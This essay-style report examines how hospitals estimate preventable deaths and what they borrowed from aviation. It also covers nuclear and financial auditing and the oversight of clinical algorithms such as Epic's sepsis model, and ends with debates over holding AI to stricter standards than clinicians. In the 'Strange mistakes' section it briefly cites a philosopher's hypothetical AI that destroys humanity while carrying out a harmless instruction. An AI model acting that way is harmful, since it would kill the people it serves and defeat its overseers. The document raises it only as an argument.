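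Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016) criticized that average in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*. Three of the four estimates came from studies that had found only 14, 12 and 9 deaths, and none of these studies explained how it determined that an injury had caused a death. For example, a patient dying of sepsis might get a preventable rash from an antibiotic to which the hospital knew they were allergic, but preventing the rash wouldn't have saved them. The national figure also relied on the assumption that all hospital patients, including newborns, had the same risk as the patients in the studies.

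A national estimate of preventable deaths is unreliable when it is based on only a handful of deaths. Fierce Healthcare reports that reviewers of about 2,800 Massachusetts hospital admissions from 2018 found seven deaths related to injuries from care and judged one of them preventable. Scaling that one death up to 33.6 million admissions gives 12,000 preventable deaths a year, and the estimate would have doubled if the reviewers had judged one more death preventable.

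A more direct method is to ask doctors to review patients' deaths and judge whether better care would probably have saved them. Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, did this at 34 English hospital trusts. Reviewers judged 3.6 percent of deaths avoidable, meaning they thought there was at least a 50 percent chance of preventing them. Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues (2020), in *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients*, pooled eight studies of this kind, covering 12,503 deaths, and got 3.1 percent. At that rate, the United States would have about 22,165 preventable deaths a year. At most about 7,150 of those would be among patients who could otherwise have expected to live longer than three months.

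The last column of this table converts each estimate into crashes of an airliner carrying 180 people.

| Source | Preventable deaths a year in US hospitals | One full airliner every |
|---|---|---|
| *Medical error* | 251,454 | 6 hours |
| Institute of Medicine, high | 98,000 | 16 hours |
| Institute of Medicine, low | 44,000 | 36 hours |
| Rodwin and colleagues | 22,165 | 3 days |
| Rodwin and colleagues, patients with over three months to live | 7,150 | 9 days |

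The low figures rest on better evidence, but they could be too high or too low. None of the eight pooled studies was American, and the reviewers agreed only moderately well. Six of the studies counted errors made before the patient reached hospital, which raises the figure. Undiscovered mistakes lower it. Shojania has estimated that about 5 percent of deaths in American hospitals involve a missed diagnosis that might have changed the outcome, and such errors are hard to find in a chart when hospitals do so few autopsies. Reviewers may also be biased. A commentary in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) suggested that some of Hayward and Hofer's reviewers wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to find fewer errors. It also suggested that most doctors didn't want to believe the high death toll from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, one of the two studies behind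 the Institute of Medicine's estimate.

Even the equivalent of one airliner crash every three days would be about 120 crashes a year, compared with ten fatal crashes worldwide in 2024. Hospitals therefore have a serious problem on any of these estimates. But we can't judge from the total whether external audit would help, because it combines deaths that an examiner might have prevented by spotting a clumsy surgeon with deaths on a ward with too few nurses.

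### What happened when hospitals borrowed from pilots

Hospitals have been borrowing from aviation for decades, with mixed results. ASPE's *Environmental Scan on Targeting Improvements in Patient Safety Through Alternative Payment Models* (2026), a review for the US health department, describes progress against medical errors since 1999 as slow and in some cases stalled. Hospital leaders are more positive. AONL's *Study finds patient safety measures surpass pre-pandemic levels* reports falling death rates at 715 hospitals between 2019 and 2024. An executive of the American Hospital Association co-wrote the study.

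The surgical checklist is medicine's best-known import from aviation. Staff pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre to confirm aloud details such as the patient's name, the site of the operation and the number of sponges. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on its use in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, New Delhi and rural Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5 percent among the 3,733 patients followed before the checklist was introduced to 0.8 percent among the 3,955 followed afterwards, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 percent. However, the study had no comparison hospitals, and staff knew that researchers were watching.

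Ontario then told all its hospitals to report publicly whether they used a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals introduced one, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but either change could have been due to chance. The results are consistent with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but they rule out anything close to the halving in the first study.

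The first study may have exaggerated the benefit, or Ontario's staff may not have used the checklist properly. Powell-Dunford, McPherson and colleagues (2017), in *Transferring Aviation Practices into Clinical Medicine for the Promotion of High Reliability*, favour the second explanation because the checklist has worked better where hospitals trained their teams and managers took part. A trial in two Norwegian hospitals (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) supports their view. It randomised the order in which surgical departments started using the checklist, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent, although the overall fall in deaths could have been due to chance.

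Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but they were reporting on themselves. Powell-Dunford and colleagues cite a project elsewhere in which staff completed the whole checklist only 62 percent of the time. An airline captain who skipped items would risk failing the next check flight.

Hospitals have also adopted crew resource management, which trains pilots to share out tasks, brief one another and challenge a senior colleague who is making a mistake. The largest study, *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010), covered 108 American veterans' hospitals. Surgical deaths fell by 18 percent at the 74 hospitals that had trained their teams and by 7 percent at the 34 that hadn't yet. Each extra three months of the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000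 operations.

The training may account for only part of those results. The trained hospitals started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the others with 15, and both groups finished at 14. Hospitals that have an unusually bad year tend to improve afterwards anyway. The link with time in the programme is harder to dismiss, although hospitals that joined early may also have been the most eager to improve.

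The effects of training can also fade. Powell-Dunford and colleagues describe a teaching hospital where training reduced operations on the wrong part of the body and objects left inside patients. These gains disappeared within 14 months of the training ending. Airlines repeat the training every year because the regulator requires it.

Hospitals copied pilots' checklists and training but seldom the examiners who make sure pilots keep using them. These studies show that these practices can help when staff take them seriously. The studies don't test external audit, because hardly any of the hospitals had it.

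### Inspectors from other power stations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. A federal regulator already had its own inspectors, and still does.

Roughly every two years, a team from the institute spends about two weeks at each plant. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch the control room and the maintenance crews. The institute then grades the plant from 1 to 5. The chief executives of the other companies see the grade, though the public doesn't, and the industry's insurer considers it when setting premiums.

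The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations uses engineers from other plants as inspectors, which answers the old argument that only local colleagues can judge expert work. An engineer from a plant in another state understands reactors but doesn't work with the people being inspected. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. The government also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, so the institute can't be credited with all of that improvement.

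Peer inspection was less effective on its own. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the company's two top executives soon left. Neither the institute nor the regulator caught the corrosion at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

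Joseph Rees called his book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because another meltdown anywhere could have closed every nuclear plant in the country. A death at one hospital doesn't threaten the others, which may even gain patients as a result. Hospitals would probably need outside pressure to inspect one another this seriously, perhaps from Medicare or malpractice insurers.

### Auditors who send the company a bill

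Codman wanted someone to audit surgeons' results the way accountants audit a hospital's finances. But financial audits have a well-known weakness, which is that the auditor is paid by the company it audits. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Enron collapsed the next year, after its accounts had hidden huge debts.

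In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Congress also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and required independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor, though the company still pays. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46 percent of the audits examined. The figure fell to 39 percent in 2024. The inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better.

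An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives a better idea of how much the payment matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 factories into two groups (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). One group carried on as before. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the payment.

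American hospitals choose and pay their accreditors in much the same way. To avoid this problem in audits of AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends stopping companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, making people wait before they move between auditor and company, and setting up an "auditor of auditors" like the accounting board. It also calls for paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the company. All of these measures would apply just as well to hospitals.

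### Which parts of the system need an aircraft

Some of aviation's methods depend on what aircraft are like. A national team can investigate every airliner crash because there are so few, but even the lower estimate of preventable hospital deaths in the United States is about 60 a day, so investigators would have to choose a sample. Aircraft record nearly everything that matters about a flight. Becker's Hospital Review describes a similar recorder for surgery, which Stanford's hospital installed in four operating theatres in 2022. It can't capture a diagnosis that a doctor missed in clinic a month earlier. Flight simulators are good enough that pilots can carry passengers, under supervision, the first time they fly a type of airliner, and Rogers doubts that medical simulators are nearly as good. A regulator can also ground a type of aircraft overnight, but an emergency department has to stay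 open.

Neither regular testing nor confidential reporting depends on aircraft. Pilots must take regular tests, and Americans who read cervical smears already work under similar rules. Pilots can also report confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and Rogers, despite his doubts, would like medicine to copy the British version of this system.

To check the gallbladder surgeon this way, somebody outside the hospital might pick one operation at random, and several surgeons in other cities would rate the recording. The reviewers wouldn't know whose operation it was, and the hospital wouldn't choose them or pay them directly. A surgeon with poor ratings would operate under supervision until a second set of recordings was good enough. The recording would show how well the surgeon operates, but the reviewers would also need the patient's records to judge whether the operation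 was necessary and whether anyone noticed the bleeding afterwards.

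## Who checks a clinical algorithm today?

Many American hospitals use software to help staff notice when a patient is getting worse. One common kind warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to an infection. Early antibiotics can save patients with sepsis, but its first signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, often have a less serious cause.

By 2021, hundreds of hospitals were using a sepsis model made by Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic medical records. Epic had built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hospitals could turn it on in the records software they already had. The FDA hadn't reviewed it, and there was little independent evidence of how well it worked.

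### What the sepsis alarm missed

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). The model gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alarm, which was within the range Epic recommended.

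Of every 1,000 patients admitted, about 66 developed sepsis. The model would have flagged 181 patients, but only 22 of them had sepsis, and it would have missed the other 44 cases. It therefore caught a third of the cases (22/66), and about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis (22/181).

Even when the alarm was correct, doctors had often already started antibiotics. Across the study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time. It flagged 6,971 patients in total, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients for each one the alarm might have helped, and a busy nurse could easily start ignoring it.

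Epic replied that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That's a fair reason not to treat Michigan's figures as typical. But it also means the model's performance depended on work that Epic left to each hospital, and no regulator checked whether hospitals had done it.

A model can also get worse after a hospital has tested it, because the patients can change while the software stays the same. This happened when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. A study of 24 hospitals found that Epic's model produced 43 percent more sepsis alerts a day, although the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off that April.

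Epic revised the model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the new version relied less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that uses the order as a clue can look accurate while adding nothing. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this kind of clue had inflated the original model's measured accuracy. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect, the original model scored 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 0.53 for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood.

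A poor predictor can still be useful if it gets staff to act sooner. In a trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, researchers randomly assigned 598 emergency patients flagged by Epic's model to ordinary care or to care in which doctors and a pharmacist saw the alert. With the alert, the typical patient got antibiotics in 2.3 hours instead of 3 and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The trial covered only one hospital system, and the pharmacist may have mattered as much as the software.

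Epic now advises hospitals to train its sepsis model on their own patients before using it. This should make the model more accurate, but two hospitals may then be running quite different versions. A good result at one hospital is then weaker evidence about the other, and each hospital has more to check for itself.

### Algorithms that count as medical devices

The FDA regulates some clinical algorithms as medical devices, and a company can't legally sell most of these until the agency clears them. The company usually has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. FDA staff read the company's test results and can demand more or refuse clearance. They don't normally test the software at the hospitals that will use it.

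This review mainly checks whether software does what the company claims, such as finding a bleed on a brain scan, and seldom whether patients do better as a result. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and published research for every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. Three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed some trials, and software that measures a bone on an X-ray may not need a trial that counts deaths, but that can't explain why so few of the other devices have such a trial.

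Once a device is on sale, its maker must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries the device may have caused. Babic and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports of problems with 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, and more than nine in ten concerned two products. The other devices may have been very safe. It's also likely that few people think to report software when a doctor misses a diagnosis, especially if the software's only error was failing to flag the condition.

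### Algorithms the FDA leaves alone

Congress took some software for doctors out of the FDA's hands in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of that law. A program isn't a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
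3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace their judgment.
4. It lets the professional examine the reasons for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that warns about a bad combination of drugs normally qualifies. The third condition used to exclude most software that gave a single answer or a risk score. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain that the FDA still thinks such software can fail the condition, but will now not enforce its device rules against it if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. Although they are lawyers who advise device companies, they wonder whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because nobody may have properly tested these scores.

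The rules are stricter for urgent decisions. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from their weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid review, but the same program counts as a device if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. The FDA (2026) reasons that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation, and that people rely too much on automated advice when they have to act fast.

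By this logic the FDA should review sepsis alarms. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists as an example of a device software that detects sepsis from a patient's information and alerts staff. The FDA had taken the same position in 2022, and in 2024 it authorised a sepsis tool made by the company Prenosis. But hospitals had for years been using alarms that the FDA had never reviewed, and such guidance doesn't by itself take them out of use.

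The company is the first to judge whether its own software meets the four conditions. If it decides that the software does, it can start selling without asking the FDA, which may not even know that the company made this judgment. Boeing's engineers also judged their employer's work, but the FAA had authorised them to do so and could take decisions back.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the new guidance as a modest change rather than a fundamental deregulation. The law firm also notes that the guidance doesn't address AI directly, although the FDA promoted it as an AI policy. The guidance leaves unclear how the FDA will treat a chatbot that answers doctors' questions, since the same chatbot might discuss a drug dose and then a possible stroke.

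### Taking off the label

Until this autumn, another federal rule gave hospitals some help judging software the FDA hadn't reviewed. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies medical records software, and hospitals need certified software to take part fully in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, a certified product that included a predictive tool had to come with a kind of label. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the label's 31 items, which included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on, and how well it performed in tests. The developer also had to manage the tool's risks.

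The label covered predictive tools supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). A hospital that bought a separate product from another company might not get a label. Even a complete label was only the developer's account of its own tool, but a hospital that read it could have noticed, for instance, that nobody had tested a sepsis model on patients like its own.

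On 26 October 2026, ONC finalised a rule that abolishes the label. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists this among the rule's main changes. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification requirements, but *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule drops 14 and revises seven. Most of the rule takes effect in late December and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

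ONC argued that developers would have more time to help hospitals and that easier certification would increase competition. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the change. That may be true, since few doctors are likely to open a 31-item label during a shift. But the label could also help the people who choose a hospital's software, and it had existed for less than two years. ONC could have shortened it or studied who used it.

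Hospitals can still ask for this information before they sign a contract. A large hospital group may well get it, but a small rural hospital that depends on one supplier has much less power to insist. For software it doesn't review, the FDA still recommends that companies explain the data and test results in plain language, so that doctors can judge the software's advice. Companies don't submit this software to the FDA, so the agency has no routine way to check the explanation.

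### Europe's delayed rules

The European Union's written rules are stricter. Most diagnostic software must already pass a review by a "notified body", an organisation that a government has approved and the manufacturer pays. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and systems used to prioritise emergency patients. Developers will have to manage risks, check their training data and keep monitoring the product after sale. Hospitals will have to assign trained people to oversee these systems and report serious incidents.

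Those duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but in July the EU delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, so European patients still depend on the older device rules. Those rules at least require manufacturers to keep collecting evidence about products in use.

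### The hospital's own test

Before an algorithm reaches a patient, a hospital committee may decide whether to use it. The committee might include doctors, nurses, computer specialists, lawyers and a senior manager. A careful committee would first have the software run for a few months without showing its predictions to doctors or nurses. Analysts would then compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. This process is called local validation. The Michigan researchers did essentially the same thing, but hundreds of hospitals were already using the model by the time they published.

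The committee also has to choose when the alarm should sound. The best choice depends partly on how many nurses are free to respond to false alarms. A distant regulator couldn't easily make that decision for every ward, which is a good reason for hospitals to do some of the checking themselves.

But many hospitals skip these tests. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65 percent used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their medical records software. Of the hospitals with models, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44 percent for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to do these tests.

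A federal report on the 2024 survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, gives higher figures. It found that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, about four-fifths reported testing it for accuracy, about three-quarters reported testing it for bias, and about four-fifths reported some evaluation after launch. The figures may be higher because hospitals improved, or because the two reports counted different things. Neither report checked how good the tests were, and both rely on what hospitals said about themselves, as did the reports of near-perfect surgical checklist use in Ontario.

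A small hospital may not be able to test for bias properly even if it wants to. Suppose it admits 2,000 patients a year and sepsis is as common there as at Michigan, so it has about 130 cases a year. If a minority group makes up a tenth of the patients, about 13 of those cases would be in that group. Suppose also that the alarm catches 60 percent of cases overall but only 5 of these 13. An alarm that worked equally well for everyone would still catch 5 or fewer of the 13 about 10 percent of the time, so this result would not be enough to show bias. The hospital would need several years of data or help from other hospitals to be sure, and by then the supplier may have updated the software.

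### Advice from the accreditor

The Joint Commission published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that works with hospitals, technology companies and patient organisations. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* asks hospitals to do seven things:

- set up policies and a governing group for AI
- protect patients' privacy and tell them about AI where appropriate
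- keep data secure
- monitor how well the tools work
- report safety problems voluntarily
- look for risks and bias
- train staff

In the part on monitoring, Joint Commission and CHAI concede that AI tools "may not undergo consistent external review", particularly in the hospitals that use them, and conclude that monitoring by the hospital is critical. They are right, but the same gap is also a reason for more external review, which they don't call for.

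The guidance on monitoring is sensible. A hospital should check a tool more often if it influences treatment than if it only helps with paperwork. Staff should regularly test tools against known answers and have someone to tell when a tool goes wrong. The supplier should warn the hospital about updates, which may call for a new test. But the guidance doesn't specify how accurate a tool must be, how often to test it, or when to switch it off, so two hospitals could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same sepsis alarm.

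Hospitals are also meant to send confidential reports of AI problems to an independent organisation, which would remove the hospital's name and share the lessons. Pilots send similar reports to NASA. Joint Commission and CHAI prefer voluntary reports because they think heavier regulation could stifle innovation. A voluntary system can work well for problems people notice, such as a tool that recommends a dangerous dose or behaves erratically after an update.

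It's much less suited to the main failure at Michigan. When the alarm stays silent, a nurse sees nothing unusual, and if the patient later develops sepsis, the staff are likely to blame the infection. To find the 44 missed cases in every 1,000 admissions, somebody has to list every patient who had sepsis and check which ones the software flagged. Hospitals already miss many injuries that are easier to notice than a missing alert.

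### A certificate for the hospital

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate based on this work. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the five areas it covers: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. The certificate is for the hospital and doesn't endorse any particular tool. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), it also doesn't assess whether the hospital uses AI for an appropriate purpose.

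Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health system, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the inspection in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked a tool from the hospital's list and asked for everything connected with it, including the contract, the hospital's evaluation data and its risk assessment. The assessor then asked staff whether they used the tool and whether it helped. An emergency nurse said staff treated the software's output as one more piece of information, like a blood test.

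This is better than reading a policy document, because the hospital couldn't steer the assessor towards its best-run project, and talking to nurses can reveal that nobody uses an expensive tool or that everybody trusts it too much. But Klein was describing an inspection his own organisation had passed, and even by his account the assessor reviewed the hospital's evaluation of the tool and didn't independently measure its accuracy. If the hospital had tested a sepsis alarm badly but documented the test well, the assessor might not have noticed.

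The table applies the four tests for an external audit to each of these checks in the United States.

| | Independent? | Routine? | Looks at actual performance? | Can compel change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | Yes, though the company supplies the data | Before sale and after major changes | In the company's tests, seldom at the hospital using it | Yes |
| Company's decision that its software isn't a device | No | Once, with no filing | No | No, unless the FDA steps in |
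| Hospital's AI committee and monitoring | No | At some hospitals | Yes, if the hospital tests on its own patients | Yes, it can switch the tool off |
| Voluntary incident reports | Yes, if they go to an outside body | No | Only through the reporter's account | No |
| Joint Commission AI certificate | Partly, since hospitals pay | Only for hospitals that volunteer | A little, by tracing a tool and asking its users | Only by withholding the certificate |

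None of them passes all four. Surgeons need a state licence before they can practise, but an alarm that the FDA has never reviewed may have no outside examiner if the hospital using it hasn't sought the certificate.

### Who is watching after launch?

Monitoring matters most for the tools the FDA doesn't review, but there is little public evidence about how hospitals do it. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians while developing and testing the software, but none of the studies described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing it after launch.

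Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, goes too far in concluding that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". Researchers who write up a new tool often stop at the launch, so a hospital may have had a monitoring plan that the study doesn't mention. The review Yesil relies on also covers only twelve studies, and Yesil doesn't name it or explain how the studies were chosen. The finding can't show that hospitals have no monitoring records, but it is a good reason to ask for them.

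It also conflicts less than it seems to with the survey in which about four-fifths of hospitals reported some evaluation after launch. A hospital's data analysts could check a model's accuracy every month without involving the doctors and nurses who use it. The analysts might miss problems that don't appear in the figures, such as an alarm that usually goes off during the shift change, when nobody is free to respond.

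It is often unclear who should do the monitoring. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this an "accountability vacuum" and uses Epic's sepsis model as one of four cases. The supplier can say that each hospital should test the model on its own patients, while the hospital assumes that a product used at hundreds of other hospitals must have been tested already. The organisations responsible for the Bristol heart unit made similar assumptions about one another. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals negotiating a contract to discuss who will do the monitoring, but leave the decision to the hospital and the supplier.

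## Should an algorithm meet a stricter standard than the clinician it advises?

In its guidance, the Joint Commission asks hospitals to keep checking how well a sepsis alarm works, but it doesn't ask them to check how often the doctors who receive the alarm would have spotted sepsis themselves. Some writers call this a double standard that could deny patients a better tool.

A "standard" can mean either how accurate a tool has to be or how much evidence of its accuracy a hospital needs. A hospital could reasonably accept software that makes as many mistakes as its doctors, yet ask for much more evidence of the software's accuracy than of the doctors'.

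### The argument from parity

In *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, Rowe (2026) defends patients who consult chatbots, some because they can't get a prompt appointment. Rowe puts the rate of diagnostic error in primary care at 10 to 15 percent, and argues that if the risk of mistakes rules out AI, it should rule out the existing system too. Without a chatbot, a patient may have to rely on a doctor who also makes mistakes, or wait several weeks to see one.

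The best-known academic version of this debate is about whether algorithms should have to explain their decisions. Many newer algorithms use deep learning, in which software adjusts a huge number of internal settings as it processes examples. Even the software's designers often can't say exactly why it gave a particular answer. In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that AI with a substantial effect on someone's life should have to give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if that meant delaying its use.

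*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that requiring software to show how it actually reached a decision sets a standard that people can't meet either. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but may have reached it on a hunch and found the reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues would ask software for the kind of reasons people give, such as which facts counted most and what would have changed the answer.

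Medicine has also long used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Surgeons performed drastic operations for breast cancer because of a convincing theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. If one model finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a more understandable one finds 80, a hospital that insists on the second will miss ten more cancers in every 100.

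This is a good argument against demanding a full explanation of every answer, but not against audits. If nobody can explain why a tool works, testing whether it works becomes more important. Investigators may also need to examine the design after a failure. On the 737 MAX, learning that MCAS pushed the nose down because the nose seemed too high would have explained little. Investigators had to know that the software relied on one sensor. Engineers can inspect and change software in a way that nobody can with a doctor's brain, so it's fair to ask more of them.

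### What people would accept

Many people want AI to be more accurate than doctors. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports a poll of 44 staff in a Danish radiology department about X-rays of arthritic knees. On average, the staff would tolerate mistakes in 11.3 percent of reports by people but only 6.8 percent of reports by AI. The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* describes a 2025 Swedish survey in which both doctors and the public wanted AI to be more accurate than people. Many members of the public wanted it to miss no serious cases. Fewer than half of those invited to take the survey replied.

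Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* that a tool slightly less accurate than a clinician may be worth using if it detects a deadly disease sooner, or if it's much cheaper, because the hospital can spend the savings on other patients. They accept that the savings have to do enough good to make up for the lost accuracy. A hospital shouldn't, for example, miss more stomach cancers so that it can treat broken ankles slightly better.

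That seems right, so no single level of accuracy suits every tool. But a hospital can make such a trade sensibly only if it knows how much accuracy it is giving up.

### The same mistake in every hospital

A common argument for holding software to a stricter standard is that one flawed model can repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used. A careless doctor harms only their own patients, while hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis model.

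Disagreement among doctors makes peer review unreliable, but it also gives patients some protection. Suppose two doctors each miss 10 percent of cases of a disease, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a patient with the disease sees both, the chance that both will miss it is 1 percent. In practice the chance is higher, because some cases are hard for everyone. But if two hospitals run identical software on the same information, the second will miss every case the first missed, so the second opinion gives the patient no added protection.

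Doctors can also all make the same mistake, as the breast surgeons did for decades. A supplier can correct a model everywhere with one update, but changing the habits of thousands of doctors can take years. Zerilli and colleagues add that powerful people, such as supreme court judges, also make decisions that affect millions. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

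On that principle, a model used in 500 hospitals should face closer scrutiny than one doctor because it can harm more people. This isn't a double standard, since a national guideline written by doctors would deserve the same scrutiny.

### No licence to lose

KevinMD's *Why accountability in medicine must guide health care AI* (2026) argues that accountability matters more than accuracy. A doctor who makes a terrible mistake can lose a licence, a job or a lawsuit. When a tool's advice is wrong, the patients and doctors who acted on it may find only a disclaimer that it was guidance and not a diagnosis.

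Zerilli and colleagues argue that people need the threat of punishment because they can be lazy, greedy or prejudiced, while software has no such motives and so doesn't need it. That may be true of the software, but the company that sells it has motives, as Boeing did. A supplier might play down a weakness to protect its sales, and a hospital might keep a poor tool because it has already paid for it.

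Hospitals seldom report doctors, so the threat of losing a licence is also weaker than it looks. That makes software's lack of a licence a fairly weak reason to demand greater accuracy from it. It's a better reason to decide in advance who must pay for the software's mistakes and who can switch it off.

### Strange mistakes

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that human minds are as hard to see into as software. But human minds work in broadly similar ways to one another, and people have had a very long time to learn how they go wrong. AI systems differ from one another and change quickly, so they may fail in ways nobody expects. Hill's main example is an AI that destroys humanity while carrying out a harmless instruction, but the argument also applies to ordinary hospital software.

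In 2015, researchers led by Rich Caruana described a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. It rated those with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home might have discharged people in serious danger. Few doctors would make that mistake, so a colleague checking for the usual human errors might not look for it.

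Hill's argument is a good reason to test software on unusual patients as well as typical ones, but it's less persuasive as a reason to expect more harm overall. A tool that makes strange mistakes can still make fewer mistakes than a doctor, and a doctor may catch some of the tool's mistakes because they look odd. The argument will also weaken for any model that stays unchanged long enough for people to learn its faults.

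### Ten thousand uses

Software is much easier to measure than a surgeon, partly because it handles so many cases. Suppose a hospital expects a tool to be wrong 2 percent of the time. In 10,000 uses it should make about 200 errors, and if its error rate doubles it will make about 400. To judge whether luck could explain the difference, an auditor needs to know how much the count would normally vary. If errors occur independently, the standard deviation, a measure of that variation, is:

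√(n × p × (1 − p))

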